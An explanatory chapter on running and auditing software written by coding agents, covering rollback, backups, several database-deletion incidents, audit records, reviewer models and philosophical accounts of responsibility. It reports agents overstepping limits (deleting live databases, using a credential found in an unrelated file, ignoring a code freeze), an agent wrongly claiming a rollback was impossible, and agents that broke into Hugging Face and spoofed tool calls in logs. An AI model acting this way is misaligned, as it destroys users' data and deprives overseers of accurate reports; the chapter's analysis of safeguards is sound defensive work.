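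### Automatic rollback and backups

Automatic rollback removes the wait for a person to act. Before the release, engineers choose measurements and set a limit for each, such as twice the usual error rate for five minutes. If the new version crosses a limit, software sends all traffic back to the old version, which has stayed running. Nobody has to understand the fault, but the software catches only faults that push a measurement past its limit. A double charge looks like two successful payments, so the 2-second wait might improve the figures. An automatic response can also spread the harm, as Microsoft's did during the gateway outage.

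Rollback is harder if the new version has changed the data. Say an agent replaces a "name" column in the customer database with separate columns for first and last names. The old program will fail when it looks for the missing column. Careful teams add the new columns first, have the program write to both the old and new columns, and delete the old one weeks later, when they no longer expect to roll back.

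Backups protect the data itself. A backup has to be a copy from an earlier time, preferably one that the agent's credentials cannot delete. A second database that continuously mirrors the first repeats a deletion within seconds, so it cannot replace a backup. Somebody also has to practise restoring the backup, because it may be incomplete, or restoring it may take two days when the business can survive only one. Even a perfect backup lacks data added after it was made. If a shop backs up at 2 a.m. and loses its database at 11 p.m. the same day, the backup will be missing 21 hours of orders.

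### Acts that nobody can take back

Nobody can restore deleted data if no copy survives. A payment to the wrong person is lost unless the recipient or a bank returns it, and a refund doesn't cancel any overdraft fee the customer paid in the meantime. If an agent publishes a password, the team can change it but cannot take back anything strangers have already copied.

Delaying an action sometimes gives a team time to stop it. If a deletion takes effect after 48 hours, or payments go out in one batch at the end of the day, someone has a chance to notice a mistake and cancel the action. A leak gives no such chance, because an outsider may copy a secret as soon as it appears. The main protection against leaks is to keep secrets away from agents that do not need them.

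### The Kiro outage of December 2025

The best-known account of an outage involving an agent's permissions comes from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, which gave it only to dispute a February 2026 report in the Financial Times. Landymore's *Amazon's Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages* summarises what four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper. They said that in mid-December, engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a live system. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" (the setup in which the service ran), and a 13-hour interruption followed. Employees said that the AI tools had the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers had not got a second person's approval, as they normally would.

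Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It said the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions. It also said that no customer enquired about the interruption and that storage and database services kept working. The company then added safeguards, including the mandatory peer review for production access mentioned earlier.

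The two sides agree that an AI tool was in use, that one service failed, and that someone had more access than they should have had, but they disagree about what to call the cause. Amazon told the Financial Times that AI's involvement was a "coincidence" and that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts. If that was how Kiro worked in December, someone either approved the step that caused the outage or had switched the requests off. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the reported deletion.

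The newspaper also reported an earlier outage involving another AI tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event did happen, but in another part of Amazon.

On both accounts, the permissions were too broad, and on the newspaper's account, a second approval was also missing. The separation between AWS's cloud regions did hold, and the failure stayed within one region in mainland China. Amazon mentions no lost data.

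Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have done the same damage, but an operator deciding how much access to give an agent also needs to know how often each would do it. If an engineer makes such a mistake once in 10,000 tasks and an agent once in 1,000, the same permission is ten times as dangerous when the agent has it. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, which is hard to assess without error rates for both. Amazon's remedy seems sensible, whatever "user error" implies about blame. A second person may miss a changed number, which is a weakness of the disputed sign-off rule in Amazon's retail business, but a request to delete a live environment is easy to recognize as dangerous.

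### Three deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs programs from chat instructions. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything. SaaStr reports that he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, yet it kept making changes. After some database queries returned nothing, the agent ran destructive commands on live business data. Lemkin had not realised that the trial and live versions of the application shared a database.

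The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. LatestLY quotes his later post that the rollback "did work", though Fortune (2025) describes him as recovering the data manually. He could easily have lost the data if he had believed the agent. The trial system was not separate from the live one, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company was introducing that separation. He also promised a mode in which the agent could only plan. According to Replit's documentation, the agent now reads the live database through a copy it cannot alter.

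Alexey Grigorev, who lost a production database in February 2026, understood his tools much better. He runs an online course platform and teaches Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud equipment to match a written description. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, which he published as alexeyondata, describes the incident. Terraform keeps a record of the equipment it manages, called a state file, and Grigorev had left his on his old computer when he moved to a new one. When Claude Code ran Terraform for a new website, Terraform found no record of any equipment and began to create everything again.

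Grigorev noticed the long list of new equipment and stopped the run. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and meanwhile fetched the old state file. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one without his noticing. It then proposed having Terraform remove everything listed in the state file, which it said would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting items one by one. Grigorev thought this logical, since Terraform had created the duplicates. But the state file now described the live course platform, so the command deleted the platform's database and servers, along with two and a half years of students' work and every automatic backup he could see.

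AWS found a backup that Grigorev could not see and restored the database, including one table with 1,943,200 rows, 24 hours after the deletion. Several safeguards had been missing. Grigorev had kept the two projects on one setup, against Claude's advice, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The database had no protection against deletion, its backups disappeared with it, and he had never fully tested a restoration.

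Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform does not control and runs every destructive command himself. Each night, software builds a new database from the latest backup and counts the rows in one table. This shows that the backup opens and contains data, but it would not reveal that half the students' marks were wrong. Rootly's interview with him, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, concludes that limiting access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command. His case also shows that understanding a tool helps little if the user doesn't check what it is about to do.

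The third deletion happened on 24 April 2026. An agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a trial system for PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. It ran into a problem with a credential and set out to delete and recreate a storage volume. It found a token for Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems, in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live database. PocketOS's founder, quoted by The Daily WTF, said the firm had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it could delete anything. The deletion also removed the backups, and the newest one he could recover was three months old.

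Three days later, the founder announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway keeps its own copies elsewhere in case of disaster. Abdelwahab explains for the company, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that a person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same request deleted the volume at once. Railway has since extended the delay to programs.

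Railway and The Daily WTF differ on how much a narrower token would have helped. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but the website made it too easy to create one with full access. The Daily WTF's writer tried the service and found that even the narrowest token could do anything within one environment. A token for managing the live system's web addresses could therefore still have deleted its database. The writer puts more of the fault on PocketOS, which left the token in a file and relied on one company for both its data and its backups.

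The recovery was also partly luck. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer lost a volume the same way. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told that customer the deletion was immediate and permanent. A third customer, who had erased data inside a database rather than the whole volume, asked for the same help PocketOS had received. The reply, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, was that the two cases were very different because Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a volume. Operators need to know exactly which actions an undo covers before they rely on it.

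Better models have not ended these accidents. Antipov (2026) reported in July, in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data.

### A vendor's survey of outages

Anecdotes like these can't show how often AI-made changes cause serious trouble, but a survey reported in October in *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) seems to. Of the 300 senior engineering leaders surveyed at large American and British companies, 81% said their organisation had had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. The leaders also estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before their teams fully understood it, and that engineers spent 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 producing code.

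Undo, which sells debugging tools, commissioned the survey, and the results suit its business. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports that Coleman Parkes, an independent research firm, carried it out. That may reduce the risk of careless sampling, but the results are still managers' estimates rather than measurements. The respondents also work on complex, critical systems, where incidents are probably common anyway.

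A company counts towards the 81% if it had even one AI-linked incident in six months, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. If a company has ten incidents, and each has a 15% chance of some link to AI, the chance that at least one is linked is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. The survey could therefore have produced nearly the same figure if AI had played a part in only 15% of incidents. It also does not show how many incidents the companies would have had without AI.

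Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* draws on several studies, including a Google survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals. It reports that developers release more software with AI, but work longer hours and fix problems after release. So repair is still a large part of the job, and somebody has to be able to do it.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why that ability tends to fade. She observed that designers automate a task partly because they consider people unreliable, but still leave people the parts the designers could not work out how to automate. Those parts are usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

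Monitoring an automated system and taking over when it fails are both harder than they sound. People are bad at watching for rare events, and even a motivated person's attention fails after about half an hour. Taking over takes more skill than routine control because something has already gone wrong, but skills decline without use. People also remember best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing what happens. Someone who has only been watching has to work out what the system is doing before they can help. Automatic control can make this worse by compensating for a growing fault until the fault is too large to correct.

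Bainbridge warned that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may require the most spending on training.

Much of this applies to coding agents. Sumner could direct the Bun rewrite because he had built the original. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the programmers who used AI fell furthest behind those who didn't in debugging. But unlike a pilot, software operators can often return to an old version before investigating, and they can practise on an exact copy.

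Programmers also lost the skill of writing machine code, and few of their employers suffered for it. Losing a skill matters less when the automation rarely fails, or when something else can repair it. With a coding agent, how much the loss matters depends mainly on how often the agent can repair its own mistakes. An agent that misjudged how the bank treats repeated charges may make the same mistake while looking for the cause of the double charges. The team would then need a person for the cases the agent handles worst.

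### Repair without the AI

An agent may also become unavailable because its vendor has an outage, withdraws a model or suspends an account. Sometimes the operator has to pause it. In July 2026 OpenAI said it had paused internal use of a model that could work for long periods on its own, and had later restored access with monitoring. Pausing an agent limits the harm whatever the cause, but it is practical for a team only if other people or tools can carry on the work.

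In the three database deletions, the operators relied heavily on recovery systems built by their vendors. AWS and Railway held copies that their customers could not reach, and Replit had a rollback feature that its own agent said would not work. Relying on a vendor is reasonable for recovering lost data, but a vendor is much less likely to know why a particular shop waits 30 seconds before it retries a payment.

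A team can find out what it can repair by practising repairs without AI. Netflix applied a similar idea to its equipment with Chaos Monkey, which switches off the company's servers at random to test whether its service keeps running. For an AI-written system, a colleague could plant a fault in a private copy, turn off the AI agents, and time how long the engineer on call takes to find the fault and restore service. If the business can survive four hours without taking payments and the engineer needs nine, the team depends on the AI for repair, however good the test results are.

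The exercise would also show why the repair took so long. The engineer might lack a password or not know whom to call at the bank, and both problems are easy to fix. If nobody can explain what a component is for, the team has found some of its comprehension debt before an outage. Repeating the exercise with agents would give a useful comparison. A team that takes nine hours alone and twenty minutes with an agent may reasonably decide to pay for a second vendor's agent as a reserve, although the reserve would be of little use if both agents made the same mistake.

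Bainbridge accepted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault and recommended teaching general strategies rather than fixed responses. An engineer who has practised on the payment service would know how to stop the retries, ask the bank which charges went through, and find the customers who paid twice. Those steps would help with many faults besides the one in the exercise.

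## Audit records and checks on the checks

After the engineer on call has stopped the double charges, the shop will want to know how everyone missed the 2-second wait, and whether they missed other changes the same way. This requires an audit, an examination of changes, records and controls by someone who did not make the changes, usually after the fact. Code review covers one change before it takes effect, and monitoring covers only the running system, but an auditor can examine a year of changes together and check whether the reviews and monitoring worked.

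### What a commit leaves out

An auditor cannot question an agent whose session has ended, and an ordinary commit does not show which model wrote the change or what else the agent did. Kainan and Hershman therefore propose a signed record that ties each commit to the logs of every agent session behind it. The table lists what an auditor would need to reconstruct the 2-second change.

| What the auditor needs | In an ordinary commit history | In the record Kainan and Hershman propose |
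|---|---|---|
| The request, such as "speed up checkout" | Only if someone copied it into the commit message | The prompts, and optionally a link to the task |
| The model and its version | No | Optional: the model the team requested and the one that ran |
| The actions the agent took | Only the edits that resulted | Files read, tools called and their results, if the log captured them |
| The evidence it saw, such as test results and guidelines | No | Tool results in the log, and optionally the guidelines it received |
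| The approval and the grounds for it | At most a name and a comment | An accountable owner and optionally reviewers, but no separate field for their reasons |

In the payment example, a record without the engineer's reasons could show that she approved the change on Tuesday, and give her name, but not whether she had considered the bank's 20-second delay. If she had added that she ran a thousand charges against the simulated bank and saw no duplicates, an auditor could check the simulated bank and find that it responded too fast.

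Software computes a digest of each log, a short string that changes if anyone alters the log, and signs a record containing the digests so that an auditor can detect later edits. Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that a valid signature does not show that the record is complete or true, and that it does not stop anyone from deleting the record. A session that bypassed the logging software leaves no log at all, so they want the gate before merging or deployment to block any change whose record is missing. On GitHub, a required check with the status "skipped" or "neutral" counts as satisfied, so the check for a record must fail when there is none.

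They would also keep the logs and the signing key out of the agent's reach. They cite an independent review of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The review found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so an agent's own account of its work is a poor substitute for a log that other software collected.

Such records would also let an auditor find changes made with a faulty model. If a vendor announced that one version of its model mishandled time limits, the shop could list every commit that version had worked on and check those first. But Kainan and Hershman only describe a design and don't report any use of it, so they offer no evidence of how complete the logs would be in practice or how many faults an auditor would find with them.

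### A healthcare platform whose operator could not read the code

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes an operator with no formal training in software who had to rely on records and checks. Coding agents had written the platform that her healthcare practice ran on. It helped with note-taking, scheduling and payroll, controlled access, and made backups. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her in June and August 2026 and, where they could, compared her answers with six months of project records.

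At the start of each session, the main coding agent reread a rulebook, lists of current tasks and known problems, and instructions for recurring jobs. The operator described the feature she wanted, and approved or revised the agent's plan before it wrote any code. The project's tests then ran on the change, and a separate agent that had not seen the development conversation reviewed it. If the change passed both, it went to a private copy of the platform, where the operator tried it herself. Every change needed her explicit approval before it reached production.

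She could also order a broader inspection, in which newly started agents searched the code and records for problems that the usual routine had missed. For difficult decisions, she asked models from several companies the same question, without showing any of them the others' answers. When she confirmed a fault, she asked the agent to fix it, look for similar faults elsewhere and propose a lesson for the rulebook. The lesson took effect only if she approved it.

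She had delegated the coding and much of the technical review, but she kept control over what entered production and what later sessions would treat as a rule. The agents could reach the code and test data, but file permissions and the system's design kept them away from the practice's live data. A mistaken agent could waste her time or produce a bad change, but unlike the agents in the three database deletions, it could not directly delete a patient's notes.

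Her approval was much better informed for some changes than for others. With a new scheduling page, she could book a few appointments and see whether it worked. A change to the backups might look the same to her whether it was right or wrong, so her approval depended almost entirely on test results and agents' reports. She followed the same steps for both, but the backup change was close to a high-autonomy change.

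### When the checks were wrong

"I don't trust a test just because it passes," the operator told Ferris and Bonilla. Her workflow included deliberately recreating particular failures to confirm that the matching test caught them. Even so, several checks gave false assurance.

Several backup monitors confirmed that intermediate steps had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed. Such a monitor could pass because a backup job had started and a file had appeared, even if the file was empty. An automated audit stopped running, and because it produced no failure, nothing alerted anyone that it had stopped.

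Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had returned results. Suppose a system has 100 checks, of which 88 pass, two fail and ten never run. Leaving out the ten gives a pass rate of 88 ÷ 90, or about 98%, although only 88% of all the checks passed. If the two failing checks then crash and return no result, the reported rate rises to 100%.

In the most serious incident, a monitor misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and disrupted the platform with repeated attempts at automated repair.

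Ferris and Bonilla also compared the operator's checks with four outside references to find gaps: three published lists of common security weaknesses and the security rule in American health-privacy law. Nobody had consulted these references while building the checks, which still covered 69 of the 84 items, or 82%. That is impressive for a list that grew mostly out of incidents and inspections by agents. But the references are public, so the models had probably seen them in training, and covering an item means only that a check for it existed. The backup monitors, for example, could have counted as coverage without showing anything about the backups.

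The study covers one operator and one platform, and Ferris and Bonilla warn that the account may be too favourable because the operator helped build both the system and its controls. They did not measure whether her workflow reduced faults or assess whether the platform was secure or lawful. The case is much stronger evidence about how checks can mislead than about whether someone without software training can safely run a healthcare system this way.

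### Four questions for any check

Ferris and Bonilla drew four concerns from these incidents. Anyone can turn these concerns into questions about a test, a monitor or a reviewing agent without reading its code.

**Does it observe the outcome itself?** The shop wants each customer to pay once, but a monitor that counts error messages would miss double charges. Comparing the bank's completed payments with the shop's orders every night would come much closer to observing that outcome. For a backup, the equivalent is to restore it and use the result, as Grigorev's nightly test partly does.

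A check that runs every night should leave a dated result to show that it ran, and something else should raise an alarm if no result has arrived by morning. That alarm can also break, as can any second alarm added to watch it. It is better to create a harmless fault from time to time, such as a duplicate order in a test account, and see whether a warning reaches a person. This tests everything between the fault and the person at once.

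**Are missing results visible?** The total number of checks should come from a list of those that ought to have run, not from the results that arrived. Missing results can also be miscounted in research on AI reviewers. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) reports checking his own records and finding that 14 review sessions had timed out, crashed or returned unreadable output, and that his analysis had scored them as reviews that found nothing. A team that treats a missing AI review as approval could merge a change that no reviewer had examined.

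The harm a false alarm can do depends on what the automated check is allowed to do. An alarm that sends an email wastes a few minutes, but one that restarts a server can interrupt people's work. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models frequently judged correct code to have missed its requirements. Such a mistake is a nuisance if the reviewer can only comment, but a reviewer that can undo changes might remove a working repair during an outage. Since waiting for a person can also do harm, a reasonable compromise is to allow one automatic attempt at an action the team can easily reverse, and then call someone.

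A check could pass all four questions and still measure something the business doesn't need, because none of them covers who chose the intended outcome or whether that choice was right. Someone still has to know, for example, that paying twice is worse than waiting 30 seconds. The questions also came from one project's incidents.

### What a clean sample can prove

An auditor who cannot examine every change can examine a random sample. Suppose the shop's agents made 10,000 changes last year, and the auditor examines 300 of them and finds no serious fault. By the same calculation as for the replayed payments, the auditor can be 95% confident that the share of changes with a serious fault is below about 3 ÷ 300, or 1%, so about 100 of the year's changes could still have one. Finding one serious fault in the sample would raise the limit to about 1.6%, or 160 changes.

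The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every serious fault in the sample. If the auditor recognises only a share *r* of them, the limit becomes roughly

1% ÷ *r*

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment with planted faults, participants recognised 30 of 71 silent defects, or 42%. An auditor who did no better could rule out only fault rates above about 2.4%, so the shop might still have 240 serious faults after a clean audit. An auditor who has never heard of the bank's 20-second delay will miss every fault of that kind, so even 10,000 clean results would be no evidence that such faults are absent. The shop can estimate *r* by planting known faults in the sample, but only for the kinds of fault it thinks to include.

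The sample also has to be drawn at random from a complete list of changes. A list of commits alone would leave out anything agents did only by running commands. If the team being audited chooses the 300 changes, it may choose the tidy ones. Last year's result is weaker evidence about next year if the shop has since switched to another model or given its agents new kinds of work.

A shop can learn very little about a small group of dangerous changes from a random sample of all changes. If 500 of the 10,000 changes affect payments, a sample of 300 will include about 15 of them. Fifteen clean results rule out only fault rates above about 18% within that group. If the auditor instead takes all 300 from the payment changes and finds no faults, the shop can be 95% confident that no more than three of those 500 are faulty, although it learns nothing about the other 9,500. For most shops this would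 be a better use of the auditor's time, since a fault in a payment does more harm than a fault in a page footer.

Sampling is also too weak to prove that something almost never happens. To be 95% confident that none of the 10,000 changes contains a serious fault, the auditor would have to examine 9,500 of them. At 10.8 minutes each, the laboratory average for people who dealt with a silent defect, that would take about 1,700 hours, or most of a working year, compared with 54 hours for the 300.

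### Auditors with the same blind spots

An AI auditor could examine all 10,000 changes much faster but, like any AI reviewer, may miss the same errors as the AI that made them. Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge this risk in the healthcare case, where the agents that wrote the code, reviewed it and carried out the broader inspections all ran on Anthropic's Claude models.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that two models from the same family are only two samples from one source, so a second review may add little. It also argues that a reviewer with no outside specification can compare the code only with itself. In the payment service, such a reviewer could see that the code waits 2 seconds but could not check whether that is the correct wait.

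Song tested how much a different reviewer helps. According to his logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. Fresh sessions of Claude and models from OpenAI and Google then looked for the errors. The table shows the main comparison, in which the reviewers saw only the finished work.

| Reviews | Planted errors found, of 150 | Share |
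|---|---|---|
| One by Claude | 56 | 37% |
| One by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | 64 | 43% |
| Two by Claude | 64 | 43% |
| One by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 | 85 | 57% |

A second review by Claude added little, as *The Specification as Quality Gate* would predict, while a review by GPT-5.4 added 29 errors to the 56 that Claude had found. If the two models' misses had been independent, though, the pair should have found

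37.3% + 42.7% − (37.3% × 42.7%) ≈ 64%

or 96 errors rather than 85. Some errors are probably hard for any model to find, and both models missed 65 of them.

The gain may also come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, rather than from its being a different model. On the 29 items Song could compare, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a gap that chance could explain. On code alone, Claude had a slightly better overall score than GPT-5.4 because it raised fewer false alarms. A weaker model from Google did no better than Claude reviewing its own work, so changing vendors does not guarantee improvement.

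The experiment also gives some evidence against relying on the original request as an outside standard, since showing GPT-5.4 the request made almost no difference to its score. However, a request is usually much less detailed than a specification, and "speed up checkout" would not help anyone find the problem with the bank.

Song worked alone and lists many limits. A program checked which errors each review had found by matching the review's words against Korean descriptions of the errors. Most of Claude's reviews in the main comparison were in English, so the program may have undercounted the errors Claude found. Results also varied a lot between runs, with two Claude reviews finding between 30% and 43% of the errors and the mixed pair finding between 45% and 57%.

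Earlier evidence from outside code review adds to the doubt about mixing models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. After allowing for accuracy, having the same developer raised this agreement by only about two percentage points on that test, and about seven on a larger collection of models. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when different companies had made them.

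These models are now old, and choosing from four answers is unlike searching for a fault in code. But if the pattern holds for code, the benefit of using a second vendor's model as an auditor may shrink as models improve. Kim and colleagues also found that a model grading other models' answers overrated the less accurate models, because it marked their mistakes as correct when it made the same mistakes. An audit by such a model could show a falling fault rate while the faults it shares with the model that wrote the code remained.

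Giving the auditor evidence from a different source may therefore help the shop more than using a different model. Neither the bank's own list of payments nor a call to someone at the bank depends on any model's assumptions about retries. Human auditors also need to be independent of the people they audit. If the auditor reports to the manager who wants more changes each month, a clean result is weaker evidence, however carefully the auditor chose the sample.

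### What audit standards cover

Rules for audits have begun to mention AI, but most concern AI systems in use rather than software that AI has changed. Kainan and Hershman note, for example, that the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, from December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type of system, and will require companies to keep the logs for at least six months in most cases. But these duties apply to the high-risk system while it operates, and do not automatically apply to a coding agent that helped to write another product. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to list the components in their software, but it does not specify a log of the agent sessions that produced it.

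Guidance for financial and internal auditors is still general. Many companies organise their internal controls using a framework from COSO, a group of American accounting and auditing bodies. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) applies the framework's five existing components, including risk assessment and monitoring, to AI. According to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*, the guidance covers AI that carries out tasks autonomously and AI that monitors other controls, so an auditor could apply it to the healthcare platform's backup monitors. The framework describes what a company's controls must include but leaves the choice of technology to the company.

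Many firms that buy software ask for a SOC report, in which an outside accountant examines the seller's controls. Schellman, which performs these examinations, wrote in an undated post that it had nothing authoritative on AI to cite from the AICPA, the American accountants' body that sets the rules. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tell auditors to ask whether the audit's scope includes a product's AI features. An auditor could ask this about a payroll program that has no AI features and not learn that AI agents had written all of it.

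The closest fit is the *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guidance. It contains 191 requirements that an auditor can test, each assigned a level from 1 (for every AI system) to 3 (for critical ones). Its appendix on coding tools covers AI-made changes directly. A Japanese translation site publishes the appendix as *AI 支援のセキュアコーディング (AI-Assisted Secure Coding)*, and the wording there may differ from the stable version 1.0. The appendix requires auditors to verify that AI-generated code always goes through human review, that teams log prompts and responses with the matching commit, and that no autonomous agent can approve, merge, sign or deploy its own work. It also requires teams to record the model, the session and any human involvement, and to reject changes whose records are incomplete.

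The healthcare operator met some of these demands. Her agents could not put their own work into production, but she could not have reviewed their code as the appendix requires. A team could also comply with the ban on self-approval without getting an independent review, by having a second session of the same model approve the change under a different identity.

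## How responsibility for an error is assigned

An audit can show which engineer approved the payment service's 2-second wait and when, but it cannot establish what she should be blamed for, partly because "responsible" has several meanings.

People cause a harm if it would not have happened without something they did. The engineer helped cause the double charges by approving the change, but so did the colleague who asked for a faster checkout and the designer who never wrote down why the wait was 30 seconds. Other people have a role that includes preventing the harm, such as watching for failed payments, even if they did nothing that day. People are accountable if they must explain the outcome and accept the consequences, and they deserve blame if they acted badly enough that resentment or punishment would be fair.

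One person can be responsible in some of these senses and not others. The shop's owner may have to apologise and pay refunds for a change she had never heard of, although nobody thinks she behaved badly. The agent was a cause of the charges, but it cannot refund anyone.

### Control and knowledge

Since Aristotle, philosophers have usually set two conditions for blame. The person must have controlled the act, which includes being able to act differently, and must have known what they were doing. Ignorance is not always an excuse, because people can be at fault for failing to find something out.

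Both conditions are harder to meet when nobody understands the change. The engineer could have refused to merge it, but she had no part in choosing the number 2. She knew the change would shorten the wait but did not know about the bank's delay. If the requester and the operator did not know about the delay either, nobody knowingly risked charging customers twice. Whether they should have known depends on how easily they could have found out. A comment beside the number would have made ignorance hard to excuse, but there was none.

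### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that with some machines, nobody meets these conditions. He began with how people divide responsibility for ordinary products. If someone burns down their house while using a candle normally, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The user knows from the instructions, written or implicit, what the product will do. This knowledge gives the user control over the product, and responsibility comes with that control.

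Instructions cannot settle who is responsible for the errors of a machine that keeps learning while people use it. Matthias imagined a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, and nobody in the building had set it to skip the 34th floor. Such a machine learns by trial and error, so it has to make some errors. Matthias concluded that society must either give up these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or find a new way to deal with harms for which it cannot fairly hold anyone responsible.

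He also rejected the remedy of having a human expert check the machine's decisions. His example was a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. If an expert were available to check every diagnosis, he wrote, nobody would need the program. A team that uses an agent to write code it could not have written itself is in a similar position.

The argument fits coding agents less well in other ways. The model behind an agent usually stays the same between versions, and the agent produces source code that people can read, whereas Matthias worried about knowledge hidden inside neural networks. Checking the 2-second wait was possible, but it took time and a question to the bank. Matthias said that supervision can be impossible "for economic reasons" as well as in principle. But when a team decides that supervision is too expensive, somebody has control over that decision.

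### Elish's moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people often blame whoever was closest to the error, whereas Matthias feared they would have nobody to blame. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the system and its designers.

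One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The staff thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The staff had made a serious mistake, but managers had known for weeks about problems with the clogged pipe that started the trouble and had chosen to keep the reactor running.

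Elish found a similar pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots responded wrongly. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus had already begun replacing tubes of that kind. Elish notes that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. An autopilot that does so counts as having worked even if the handover itself was the problem, which leaves only the pilot to blame.

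Code review can put a reviewer in the same position. If a company requires a person to approve every change, an agent's mistake in production is also, by definition, a reviewer's mistake. Amazon's "user error" explanation of the Kiro outage resembles this pattern, though the engineers may have had much more control than the pilots did.

Elish does not claim that this always happens. When software in the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, newspapers blamed the computer, partly because the coverage came after months of investigation. She also accepts that automation has made flying much safer. She objects to who gets the blame, but her argument does not settle how much blame a pilot or reviewer deserves for a real mistake.

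### Meaningful human control

A company might try to avoid both problems by keeping a person in charge of the agent. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to specify what this requires, mainly for weapons, though they intended their account to cover other systems, such as self-driving cars. They argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, since that person might only press a button when a light comes on. Even someone whose actions make a difference may lack meaningful control if they cannot understand what the system can do.

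"Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems: A Philosophical Account" proposes two conditions for keeping such systems under meaningful human control. The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its environment. The "tracing" condition requires that an outcome can always be traced back to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system.

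The agent that shortened the wait failed the tracking condition because its action didn't respond to the shop's good reason for not charging people twice or to the relevant fact of the bank's delay. The shop could have fixed this without making anyone read more code, for example by blocking any change that produced duplicate charges in a simulation with the bank's real delay. The reviewer's name on the commit makes the tracing condition easy to meet formally, but if she only glanced at the diff, she was in much the same position as the person pressing the button.

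These conditions are useful because a team can apply them before anything goes wrong. They are harder to use for dividing blame afterwards, since several people's decisions can contribute to a system failing them.

### Whether there is a gap at all

Some philosophers reply to Matthias that somebody chose to deploy the machine. Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on human choices rather than on the complexity of the technology. People already hold a drunk driver responsible for a crash even if he was too drunk to control the car, because he was in control when he started drinking and knew he would be driving home. Similarly, an operator who lets an agent change a payment service without reading the change may not foresee double charges, but knows that nobody will have checked for them.

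This reply works well against an operator who took a careless risk, but less well against one who tested the change, released it to a few users first and compared the payments every night, and whose customers still lost money. That operator chose to deploy the change but did not act badly, so there may be nobody to blame.

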